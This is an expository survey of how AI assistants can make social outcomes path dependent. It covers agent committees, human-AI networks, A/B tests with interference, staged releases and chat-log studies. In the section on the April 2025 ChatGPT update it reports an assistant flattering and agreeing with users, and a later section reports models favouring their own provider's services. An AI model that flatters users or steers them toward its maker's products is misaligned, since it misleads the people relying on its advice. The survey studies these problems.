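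The successful forecasts also describe averages. The largest standard error in the full simulations was four percentage points over 100 runs, which implies that single runs had a standard deviation of about 40 points. This variation occurred near the tipping point, where some cascades died out and others spread through the network. A developer could give the odds of each outcome there but could not predict the result of a single run.

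The study covers one small model, one prompt and four posts. If people make some of the decisions, the developer also needs to know how they respond. Asking the same person 200 times would not give independent answers.

### Committees that change their minds

Agents that read each other's arguments are much harder to predict than agents that see two numbers. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and chose one of three options. In each round, every agent read up to 15 earlier arguments, wrote a new one and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

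In one experiment, the researchers removed all randomness from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that an exact repeat of a discussion produced the same text. They then gave the committee 12 policy scenarios, each in 20 versions that differed in wording or formatting but had the same facts and options. The discussions still diverged over the rounds, and the committee often reached a different decision. When the agents gave a single judgement without discussion, their decisions tended to vary less. Discussion had apparently amplified the small differences that the changes in wording or formatting introduced.

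A second experiment used GPT-4.1 mini through its commercial interface, with identical text and the temperature set to 0. The repeated discussions diverged here too, although many users expect this setting to give the same answer every time.

The design of the committee affected how fast this happened. In one health scenario, the measured growth rates imply that the gap between two runs grew by these factors between rounds 3 and 20:

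| Committee | No roles | Roles such as chair |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A mix of models | 5.0 | 2.4 |

Mixing models to avoid shared errors would have made this committee's discussions much less repeatable when the agents had no assigned roles. Showing the agents only three earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it.

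Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the committees are chaotic in the mathematical sense, and they didn't test whether the changed decisions were worse. If two options are about equally good, it may not matter much which one the committee picks.

These results limit where Baumann and Starnini's method applies but do not contradict it. Their formula assumes that each decision depends only on the post and two numbers, and they acknowledge that it would fail for agents with memory. No tester can measure the response to every possible discussion, but a developer could run a committee on many rewordings of a question and report how often it reaches each decision. A single run might look sensible and still give a decision that most rewordings would not.

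### People and AI agents in one network

Some experiments put people and AI agents in the same network. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged writers in a five-by-five grid. Each writer saw the stories from neighbouring positions, chose one and elaborated on it. The experiment ran for 25 rounds, with a new writer at each position every round. Every network started from the same story, in which John can't find his key because his cat is playing with it.

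The researchers compared a network of people, a network of GPT-4o agents and a mixed network. In total, 879 people took part as writers. A separate group of readers rated the stories for creativity on a scale of 1 to 5. The AI-only stories averaged 3.6, the human stories 2.5 and the mixed network's stories 2.3.

The AI-only network began with the most varied stories, but they drifted towards common themes, such as the cosmos, and became less varied. Stories in the human network kept John, the cat and the key. Stories in the mixed network became more varied and ended as the most varied, perhaps because people preserved parts of the story while the AI agents kept adding new ideas.

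However, these are single worlds. A grid of 25 positions over 25 rounds needs 625 contributions, and the human-only condition had exactly 625 people, so it can have had only one network. The differences could have come from the mix of writers or from an early story that happened to catch on.

A larger follow-up by the same group, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, included 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. Mixed networks again had the most varied stories, and people in them wrote more varied stories than people in human-only networks. Combining different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, gave part of the same benefit.

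Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a similar grid to study opinions on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Over eight rounds, participants chose the neighbouring statement that they thought the group would most likely agree with, then reworded it to reflect the group's views. One network had 200 people and another had 100 people and 100 Grok agents, with a new participant for every turn. The researchers also ran the same task in 21 networks made up only of Grok agents.

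They scored each statement as 1 if it blamed red meat, −1 if it did not and 0 if it was neutral, and used the variance of these scores as a measure of polarisation. It started at almost 1 and fell in every condition:

| Network | Number of runs | Final polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 |
| Grok agents only | 21 | 0.36 on average |
| People and Grok agents | 1 | 0.20 |

The mixed network looks the least polarised, but the AI-only runs varied so much that a single run can establish little. The confidence interval around their average implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, so two identical AI-only networks could easily have differed by more than the 0.25 that separates the mixed network from the human one. If networks with people vary as much, this difference may be due to chance. Gaubert and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan more runs.

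The instructions also affected polarisation. In another 21 networks, the Grok agents were told to give their own opinion instead of looking for agreement, and the final polarisation averaged 0.57. A developer could therefore change how much an assistant's users end up disagreeing by changing a single instruction, although this experiment tested only agents.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given the same AI assistant to several identical groups of people, kept the groups apart, and compared how widely their outcomes varied. In the storytelling and opinion grids, the AI agents were fellow participants, not advisers.

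*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) comes closer, because it repeats each condition with separate groups. In the mixed part of the experiment, each group of 20 drivers chose between roads over 40 rounds. Eight groups had 5 GPT agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15, for a total of 240 people and 240 agents. But the agents were other drivers, and nobody could ask them for directions. The groups with more people also filled up first, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the mix from the effect of when people joined.

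An experiment on a shared assistant would need at least three conditions: groups without an assistant, groups whose assistant has no information about earlier choices, and groups whose assistant can look up what earlier members of the same group chose. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of a shared adviser, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of feedback. Without such an experiment, nobody knows how large U is for people who share an assistant.

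### When simulated people behave like real ones

A developer could try to fill this gap by simulating the people. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested how well that works by putting 12 language models through five classic experiments with published human results (*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*).

One of them is the public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot pays 0.4 points to every player, so the group gets 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically contribute about half of their points in the first round and about 15% by the tenth, as they see others giving less.

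Eight of the 11 models with enough data came within ten percentage points of the human level in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven of the 11 contributed more at the end than at the start. In a much simpler simulation, where players give roughly what they expect others to give, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, which followed the human pattern better than almost all the language models did.

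This is a serious problem for parallel-world experiments, which are about how a society develops after the first choices. The models also reacted differently to changes in the rules. Letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison.

The models' tipping points did not match those of human groups either. In human experiments, a committed minority can overturn a group's convention once it makes up 21–25% of the group. Of the seven models with a measurable tipping point, two tipped at 20% and five tipped only at 30% or more.

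Some models may have reproduced results from experiments described in their training data. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other can accept it or refuse and normally get nothing. When Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused got 40 points, only one of the 12 models refused the offers below 40 and accepted the rest, as the new rule required. Another, Qwen3-32B, began refusing offers of up to 30 points but still accepted 33 and 37. Its limit was close to the one usually reported for people in the original game.

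Irrelevant details in a prompt could affect an agent's choices more than the rules of the game. In a game where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, listing the two options in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. A developer who used that model to simulate people could get opposite forecasts from two equally sensible prompts.

For path dependence, it also matters whether simulated worlds vary as much as real ones. In the same game, Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of every standard run, so a tester would have concluded that the outcome was perfectly predictable. But in the song experiment, most models' worlds differed from one another more than human worlds did. Simulated worlds can make U look too small or too large, and no single correction would fix both errors.

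Bin Tareaf grades claims from simulated societies as exploratory, robust or transferable to people. None of the findings was transferable, and only one was robust: agents that repeatedly try to pick the same name as a partner end up with a shared convention. The benchmark covers only open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the strongest current models might do better. But size alone did not make the models consistently more humanlike, since larger models in the Qwen3 family behaved more like people in one game and less like them in another.

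Conversation is also hard to imitate. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) compared language models with 187 groups of four people who discussed a survival problem. In early trials, discussions written by the models developed in ways that never occurred among people, so the researchers gave the models transcripts of the human discussions instead. In a test of feedback, this workaround would remove the feedback being tested.

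Simulated worlds are most trustworthy when the real population will also consist of AI agents, such as agents that shop or share posts for users. The simulation then tests the product itself, as long as each agent has the same model, instructions and information as it will after release.

If the real users are people, a developer first needs evidence that the simulation matches human groups on a similar task. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes one way to check this: agents take the roles of the members of real groups and hold the same discussions, and researchers compare the simulated and real groups on the effects of each treatment and how much members disagree. To forecast path dependence, the simulation would also have to match how outcomes change over time and how much they differ between groups.

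Even without that evidence, simulated worlds can help a developer decide what to test with people. If an early lead keeps growing in a simulation, the developer can repeat the set-up with a few human groups. If it doesn't, that may just be because the simulated users were easier to predict than real ones.

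## A/B tests and staged releases

A developer who already has millions of users can try a new version on some of them instead of simulating people. In an A/B test, the developer randomly chooses which users get the new version and which keep the old one, so the two groups initially differ only by chance. If their average results then differ by more than chance can explain, the new version must have caused the difference.

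To predict a full release from this comparison, the developer has to assume that one user's version doesn't affect another user's outcome. This assumption holds for a headache tablet, because one patient's tablet does nothing for another's headache, but not for a vaccine, because vaccinated people infect fewer of their neighbours. An experiment has interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome.

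### What the comparison leaves out

Let T be the share of people who use the new version. Suppose the new version changes its own user's outcome by a, and that everyone's outcome also changes by b·g(T), whichever version they use. The function g describes how this social effect grows with T, and b sets its size. With c for everything else, the average outcomes are

new version: c + a + b·g(T)

old version: c + b·g(T).

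An A/B test subtracts one from the other, which leaves a. A full release moves T from 0 to 1, so its total effect is

a + b·(g(1) − g(0)).

The test does not measure the second term, so adding more users makes the estimate of a more precise but gives no information about b.

For example, suppose people rate their latest purchase at 7 out of 10 on average. A new version of an assistant orders products by itself, so its users no longer visit shops' websites or write reviews. Its advice is as good as the old version's, so a = 0. While fewer than 30% of buyers use it, the remaining reviews are enough to expose bad products. Above 30%, reviews become scarce and everyone's purchases get worse. Once everyone uses the new version, the average rating has dropped by two points, so b = −2. The function g(T) stays at 0 up to 30%, then rises linearly to 1.

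| Share using the new version | Rating, new version | Rating, old version | A/B result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | – | – |

A 5% trial shows no difference because the harm hasn't started, and a 50% trial shows none because the harm reaches both groups equally. The developer could notice the harm in the 50% trial only by comparing both groups with the period before the trial, when the season, prices and products on sale were also different.

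If the new version's advice were half a point better, an A/B test of any size would show a half-point improvement, but the full release would still lower the average rating by 1.5 points.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, calls these two quantities the effects of a local and a global intervention. Recruiting strangers keeps participants from affecting each other, but it doesn't turn one quantity into the other, because each participant still lives among people outside the trial. The formula is also a simplification, because a can depend on T. For example, someone who leaves a social network while their friends stay may lose touch with them, which is less of a problem if the friends leave too.

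A recent trial of AI assistants has the same limit. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

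Their friends, however, could carry on using AI. If everyone gave it up, participants would receive such questions as well as ask them, which might reduce loneliness further. But friends who had lost their own assistants might have less time to help. The trial can't show which effect would be larger, because it hardly changed the share of people using AI. The direct effect is also somewhat uncertain, because 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.

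### When both versions learn from the same data

Users can affect one another through an assistant without meeting. If the developer keeps training both versions on data from all users during an A/B test, each version learns from users' interactions with the other. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error in the comparison symbiosis bias.

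Suppose the old version of a shopping assistant sometimes recommends an unfamiliar product to find out whether it is good. This exploration lowers its users' ratings by one point on average. If all users take part, the knowledge gained raises everyone's ratings by three points. The new version never explores and always recommends the product with the best record so far. Without any exploration, the average rating is 5.

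- If everyone has the old version, the average is 5 − 1 + 3 = 7.
- If everyone has the new version, it is 5.
- If each version has half of the users, exploration produces half as much knowledge, worth 1.5 points, and both versions learn it. Users of the old version average 5.5 and users of the new one 6.5.

The new version rates one point higher in the test, but releasing it to everyone lowers ratings by two points. It did well in the test because it benefited from exploration whose downsides fell only on the old version's users.

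In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) worked out when shared data makes the worse version look better. They studied bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs and learn from the results. The test picks the wrong winner if the worse algorithm explores too little, but still picks the right one if it explores too much. A "greedy" algorithm, which always takes the option with the best average so far, can get stuck on an inferior option when it runs alone, and its losses keep growing with every choice. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its total expected loss stays below a fixed limit.

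A greedy algorithm running alone can get locked into a poor choice by an unlucky start, much like the assistant that recommends the product with the most reviews. In an A/B test with shared data, the other version's exploration keeps correcting the greedy algorithm. The test can therefore hide the tendency to lock in until the developer releases the greedy version to everyone and the exploration stops.

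Brennan and colleagues measured the bias in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, which became available ten at a time. They compared four ways of recommending items, including random choice and two methods based on similarities between users or between items. In the worst cases, the ordinary A/B test overestimated by a factor of nearly ten how often users would take up an algorithm's recommendations. The bias usually shrank as the algorithm's share of users grew, because the algorithm then benefited less from the other algorithm's exploration.

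Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a test on a recommender system with millions of users. In some countries (the treated ones), the system promoted recently published items. In the others it followed the old rules, but both groups added to the same training data. Among the countries under the old rules, engagement with recent items was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. Among the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. The system had probably learned from the treated countries which new items people liked, and then recommended them elsewhere. As Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, this evidence is not fully rigorous, because it rests on a correlation between countries.

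### The cost of keeping data apart

The obvious remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, but each version then has less data to learn from than it would after a full release. In the example, if each version had half of the users, the exploring version would score 5 − 1 + 1.5 = 5.5 and the greedy version 5. The better version now wins the test, but the measured difference is only a quarter of the true one.

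An A/B test can again favor the worse version if the groups are unequal in size. Suppose the exploring version is new and only 5% of users have it. Exploring lowers its ratings as much as it would in a full release, but it gets only a twentieth of the data, so it scores 4.15 against the greedy version's 5. The developer would abandon a version that would have raised ratings by two points. Making the two groups equal in size and leaving all other users out of the comparison avoids part of this problem, but both groups still have less data than a full release would provide.

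Brennan and colleagues also tested a stricter separation, in which each version can recommend only its own half of the items. This design reduced the bias most in their main simulation, but it introduces another error if one version depends more than the other on having many items to choose from.

Li and colleagues add the practical objection that a company running many tests at once would have to store separate data and train separate models for each. Separation also can't be complete for an assistant that reads the web, since users of both versions post reviews on the same sites.

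Giving everyone the same version and switching it every week or so avoids running two versions at once. But the reviews people write under one version remain when the next one starts. Demand also changes from week to week for unrelated reasons, as it does for umbrellas in a rainy season.

### Randomising whole communities

A developer can also randomise whole communities, such as towns, schools or countries, instead of individuals. If everyone in a treated town gets the new version, the comparison with untreated towns includes the effects people have on their neighbours. The comparison measures the total effect if nothing passes between towns. If something does, the remaining bias in the model by Brennan and colleagues is proportional to the strength of the links that cross community borders. In the exploration example, the ordinary test was wrong by three points, showing a gain of one instead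 of a loss of two. If a fifth of the learning crossed borders, the community test would be wrong by 0.6 points and show a loss of 1.4.

Randomising clusters of users makes the results less precise. A million users in 20 towns provide closer to 20 independent observations than to a million, and fewer still if some of the towns influence one another. In the simulation, randomising clusters gave wider margins of error and removed less bias than separating the data, but it did not leave either version short of data.

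People may also ignore their assignment. Felton describes a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani in which whole clusters of people were supposed to leave social media, but only about a third of the people around the main participants did. The trial therefore tested a partial withdrawal, though its results still suggest that leaving together has a larger effect per person than leaving alone.

A two-stage design gives more information. The developer sets the share of users in each community who will get the new version, such as 0%, 25%, 50% or 100%, and then chooses those users at random. Comparing users within a community estimates a, and comparing communities traces b·g(T).

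No community trial can capture everything that happens when a whole country adopts a system, partly because institutions adapt too. Felton points out that news outlets publish more negative stories because these spread well on social media. Manufacturers might similarly redesign their products to suit an AI assistant, but they would be unlikely to do so because of a trial in 20 towns.

### Releasing in stages and extrapolating

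Developers often release a new version to a small share of users and raise the share in steps. They can learn something about g(T) from these steps that they can't learn from a single test, provided they track the average over all users as well as the gap between the groups.

In the exploration example, the greedy version leads by one point at every step. But the average over all users falls from 7 before the release to 6.9 when 5% of users have it and 6.0 when 50% do. Li and colleagues suggest that if giving more users the apparent winner makes overall results worse, the test may have picked the wrong version. This decline is easy to miss if the season or the economy also moves the average.

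Statisticians have tried to predict the results of a full release from its early stages. Bayati, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Higher-Order Causal Message Passing for Experimentation with Complex Interference*, simulated releases to 10%, 20%, 40% and 50% of users. Their method doesn't require a map of who influences whom. It learns to predict outcomes at each moment from the share of users who have the new version and the average and spread of outcomes the moment before. It then uses this rule to project outcomes if everyone has the new version and if nobody does.

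In tests on simulated networks and a real network of users of the streaming site Twitch, the method's estimates were close to the true total effect. An older method, which fits a curve through the average outcome at each stage, did worse when the stages were short because the outcomes had not settled before the next stage began. The new method also worked when the social effect grew until half of the users had the new version and then shrank. The stages stopped at that peak, but the curve had already been flattening before then, and the method included a squared term that let the curve bend back down.

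A tipping point may give no such advance sign. In the example with the missing reviews, the average rating is 7 at every stage up to 20%, so any reasonable method would predict 7 for the full release instead of 5. Continuing to 50% reveals the fall, but the forecast then depends heavily on which curve the developer draws:

| Curve | Predicted rating at full release |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the 40% and 50% stages | 5.0 |
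| Cubic curve through all four stages | 3.6 |
| Quartic curve through all four stages and the rating before release | 8.7 |

All of these curves fit their data perfectly, and the example has no random error. The straight line gives the right answer only because the example assumes that damage grows linearly after 30%. If there were another threshold at 70%, the straight line would be wrong too. Data from below a threshold can't show what lies above it, so extrapolation needs an assumption about the shape of g that data from the early stages can't confirm.

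The formula also assumes that T alone determines the social effect. With an S-shaped response, the population's history matters too. Going back to 20% of users after passing a tipping point may not undo the damage, because reviewers who have lost the habit may not start again. Near the tipping point, one society might cross it while an identical one does not, and in a staged release the developer sees only one of them.

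### People and AI agents on one platform

An average over all accounts can also mislead a developer when some accounts belong to AI agents. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) presents a method for estimating the effect on people when the developer can't tell which accounts are human.

The developer starts with a rough probability that each account is human, perhaps from a bot detector, and forms groups with different average probabilities. As a simplified example without social effects, suppose a change raises activity by 0.32 in a group that is 80% human and lowers it by 0.22 in a group that is 20% human. If h is the effect on people and m the effect on machines, then

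0.8h + 0.2m = 0.32 and 0.2h + 0.8m = −0.22.

The solution is h = 0.5 and m = −0.4. The full method also raises the treated share in steps. Like the method by Bayati and colleagues, it estimates how earlier outcomes and the treated share affect later outcomes.

The researchers tested it on a simulated dating site with 100 people and 100 bots, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people had cheerful personalities and the bots cynical ones. The site showed a success story about a couple to 20%, then 50%, then 80% of users. To find the true effect, they also ran the same site with the story shown to everyone and with it shown to nobody, which real platforms can't do.

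The story raised the people's activity by 0.505 actions per round and lowered the bots' by 0.418, so the average over all accounts rose by only 0.043. Methods that did not separate people from bots estimated almost no effect. With a fairly accurate bot detector, the new method's estimates of the effect on people were off by 0.037 on average.

The method assumes that the probabilities are right on average for each group, and that influence spreads widely through the population without depending on a few strong ties. Its equation has no thresholds, so it can't predict a tipping point beyond the last stage. The test shows that the method can separate two kinds of account, but not whether its assumptions fit a real platform, because a language model played the people as well.

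### The dispute over social-media experiments

Researchers have argued for years about the gap between the individual and social effects of social media. One of the largest experiments took place on Facebook around the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users and showed the treatment group fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Such posts made up 36% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54% for the control group.

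After up to three months, the researchers found no measurable change in eight attitudes, including hostility between the parties and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each attitude. The paper's title is a broad statement about polarisation, but its abstract limits the conclusion to this reduction during this election.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky et al., 2025) argues that such results don't rule out effects on society. It compares the experiments to a test on an electricity grid. If researchers increase demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing happens. If they increase it at enough substations, the whole grid fails. In both cases, the treated and untreated substations end up alike, so the researchers might wrongly conclude that demand has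 no effect on blackouts.

Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so the experiment included only about one in 10,000. The treated users' feeds still depended on friends whose feeds had not changed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to inferring a platform's effect from what happens when people use it less. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would still speak the language, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Political views formed over years may similarly outlast a three-month change to a feed.

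The experimenters have acknowledged several of these limits. In *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) describe a related experiment in which people left Facebook or Instagram before the same election and became slightly happier. They defend randomised experiments as the best way to test causes, because people who choose to use social media less may differ in many other ways. But they add that results could differ "if everyone quit together", and that their co-authors disagree about how far to generalise.

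Felton defends individual trials for a different reason. They measure what happens to a person who quits while others carry on, which is what someone deciding whether to quit needs to know. Felton recommends adding community trials, studies of school phone bans and national age limits, and interviews, without reducing the number of trials.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues are right on the logic, since an estimate of the effect on individuals doesn't measure the social effect. But for the same reason, a null result for individuals is no evidence that the social effect is large, or even harmful. The Facebook experiment did make it much less plausible that a steady supply of like-minded posts is what keeps each user polarised from month to month. Anyone who still thinks these posts polarised the country has to explain it by slow changes over years or by effects that pass between people.

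Individual trials can also detect some lasting effects if they test a change in both directions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this on X. Users switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities, according to Nature Asia, while switching users the other way had little effect. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An AI developer could likewise give some users a new version, then switch them back and check whether they return to how they were before. This would detect path dependence within one user's history, but not in a whole society.

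### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The flattering ChatGPT update is the best-known case of an AI assistant that passed its A/B tests and then failed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

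The update had looked good in offline tests and A/B tests. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, for some time, but none of the checks required before release measured it. A flattering model can do well on the clicks and usage figures that the A/B tests recorded. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination.

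The tests missed the flattery because they lacked a measure for it. It affected each user directly, so it belongs to a in the formula, and the tests could miss it even without interference. Scoring the answers in OpenAI's A/B test for flattery would probably have revealed it, even with a small number of users.

The case is not itself proof of path dependence, because OpenAI released the update only once, to one population.

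OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and deciding that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, having concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. These changes make OpenAI more likely to notice harm to individual users, but they would not reveal a social effect that starts only when 30% of people have the new version. To detect one, OpenAI would have to hold a release at several intermediate shares of users long enough to see whether everyone's results change, but this update went from a small test to all users in about a day.

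## Records of systems already in use

After a full release, researchers can study records left by the system and its users, such as chat logs, program code and posts. These records cover far more people than most experiments do, and those people are using the system for their own purposes. However, a deployed system has only one history, so researchers can't estimate U from its records. The records can show that something changed, or that later choices resemble earlier ones. But a resemblance doesn't prove path dependence, because early and late users may like the same things, as with the first 30 agents in the song experiment.

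### People and a model that learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people and then learn them again, until a whole population is sure of something false. The paper supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation and real chat logs.

To illustrate the mathematical model, suppose 100 people and an assistant are estimating how long a vacuum cleaner lasts. In every round, each person gets a new, imprecise measurement and tells the assistant their current belief. The assistant combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although their own earlier beliefs went into it, so they count the same measurements twice. They then pass the result back to the assistant.

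Let N be the number of people plus the assistant, λ₁ the weight that the assistant gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the assistant's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of an old measurement by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this is less than 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the early measurements outweigh all the later ones and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong value. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

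The estimate the group settles on can still be very close to the true value, because it is a weighted average of mostly early measurements, and an average of many independent measurements is usually accurate. Suppose a single measurement is typically off by a year, the two weights are equal, and (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1.1. By the model's equations, 100 people would settle on an estimate that is typically off by about a week. Identical groups would settle on slightly different estimates, which is path dependence, but few buyers would mind such small differences. Path dependence would matter much more if the early measurements shared an error, for example because the first batch of machines was faulty. Good news about later batches would then barely change anyone's mind.

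The simulation used 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the agents consulted an authority that summarised the whole group's opinions. On all four topics, they ended up near one extreme. But the researchers had told them that the authority was an expert and how much to trust it, and the agents had no outside evidence to weigh against its view. Language models also often fail to imitate how human groups develop, as the earlier benchmark of simulated societies showed.

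### Chat logs before and after a new version

Qiu and colleagues studied real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 chats between April 2023 and May 2024. The users had accessed ChatGPT's models through a website and agreed to share their chats. The researchers extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if randomly chosen pairs of concepts are unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. They mostly looked at the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

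If feedback narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. On these moral, political and religious concepts, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

The researchers also expected diversity to fall faster whenever the site switched to a new version, because the new version would have learned from more recent human text. They fitted separate trends before and after three such switches. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a bend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. Results on the other measures were mostly similar for two of the switches but mixed for the third.

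The effect seems to be small. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, Qiu and colleagues adjusted for the date, the user's language and other differences. Each new version was associated with a fall of about a tenth of a standard deviation on three of the six measures of diversity, and almost no change on the other three. A fall of that size would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Only two of the six results were statistically significant.

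New versions also differ from old ones in ability and style. If a new version is better at some kinds of task, people will bring it more of them, even if it has learned nothing from its users. A bend in the trend can therefore show that the new version changed what people typed, but not that a feedback loop caused the change. Users may also have moved some kinds of work between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but the researchers doubt this explains the difference in moral and political concepts. They call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

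Diversity can also fall without path dependence, because the model might push every society in the same direction, as with the flattering ChatGPT update.

### Habits from the first few chats

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) uses part of the same collection to study how people's first attempts shape their later use. It follows 7,955 users across about 140,000 conversations and separates what people asked for from how they phrased it.

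People kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate of about two for every three conversations. But after about five conversations, the average regular user had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request.

Users also tended to keep using the phrases they started with. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Each of the 13 words and phrases the researchers chose was between 5.7 and 49.4 times as common in the later conversations of users who had used it early. For the baselines, a comma and the letter "b", the ratio was just over 2.

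Some people are polite by habit and would say "please" in their first chat and their hundredth, whatever happened in between. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving each user a separate baseline in a statistical model. But whether someone said "please" early on is also fixed for each person, so the model can't really separate the effect of the first chats from a lifelong habit. The researchers accept that their data can't establish causes.

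The records also include 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available. Their phrasing changed about as much as a new user's does, so their habits were not permanent. But they had chosen to switch, and people who try a new model may also be more willing to try new phrasings.

If early habits do last, each person's behavior is path dependent, but that alone does not make a population unpredictable. Suppose 10,000 users each toss a coin on their first day to decide whether to say "please", and never change. Each user's later behavior depends entirely on one chance event, yet in almost every world between 49% and 51% of users will say "please", because the chance events cancel out. Conversely, each buyer in the Pólya urn chooses only once and forms no habit, but the market as a whole is highly path dependent.

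Zhu and colleagues found no sign that users influenced one another, because different users' phrasings did not grow more alike over time. A developer could create such influence by training the next model on the chats, since one person's habits might then affect the answers that others get.

### The software that models choose

Programming offers a more direct route for feedback. A model writes code using a popular library (a package of ready-made functions), the code ends up online, and the next model trains on it, which can make that model more likely to use the same library.

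Models seem to favour familiar libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that did not name a library. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. When the researchers asked for the initial code for a database project, every model chose the library SQLAlchemy at least 99% of the time.

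Twist and colleagues also found it worrying that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, when thousands are in wide use. But the reference solutions used only 34, so the tasks may not have called for more variety.

The models' recommendations poorly predicted which libraries they used, so a tester who asks a model which library is best may learn little about the code it will write.

Models also tend to favour the company that made them. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that several cloud providers' services could handle equally well, and compared models linked to one of these providers with three that were not. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the unlinked models did when writing single pieces of code, and 39.2 points more often when working as an agent on a ten-file project.

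An early choice often persisted through a project. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in the first file of 75.6% of its projects. In those projects, Google's share of four later files averaged 90.3%, although the tasks in those files did not depend on the first file.

A model that always prefers Google would produce the same pattern without any path dependence. Catal and colleagues therefore made the first choice themselves for three models, either by supplying finished code or by instructing the model to use a particular provider. The later files largely followed that choice. They followed it 20 to 28 percentage points more often when the provider was the model's own. Persistence remained between 66% and 87% when the models wrote the first file without knowing what the later ones would be.

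This is much stronger evidence than the chat logs, because the researchers could restart the same project with a different first choice. But it shows path dependence only within one project. The accidents of thousands of separate projects could cancel out across the market, as with "please".

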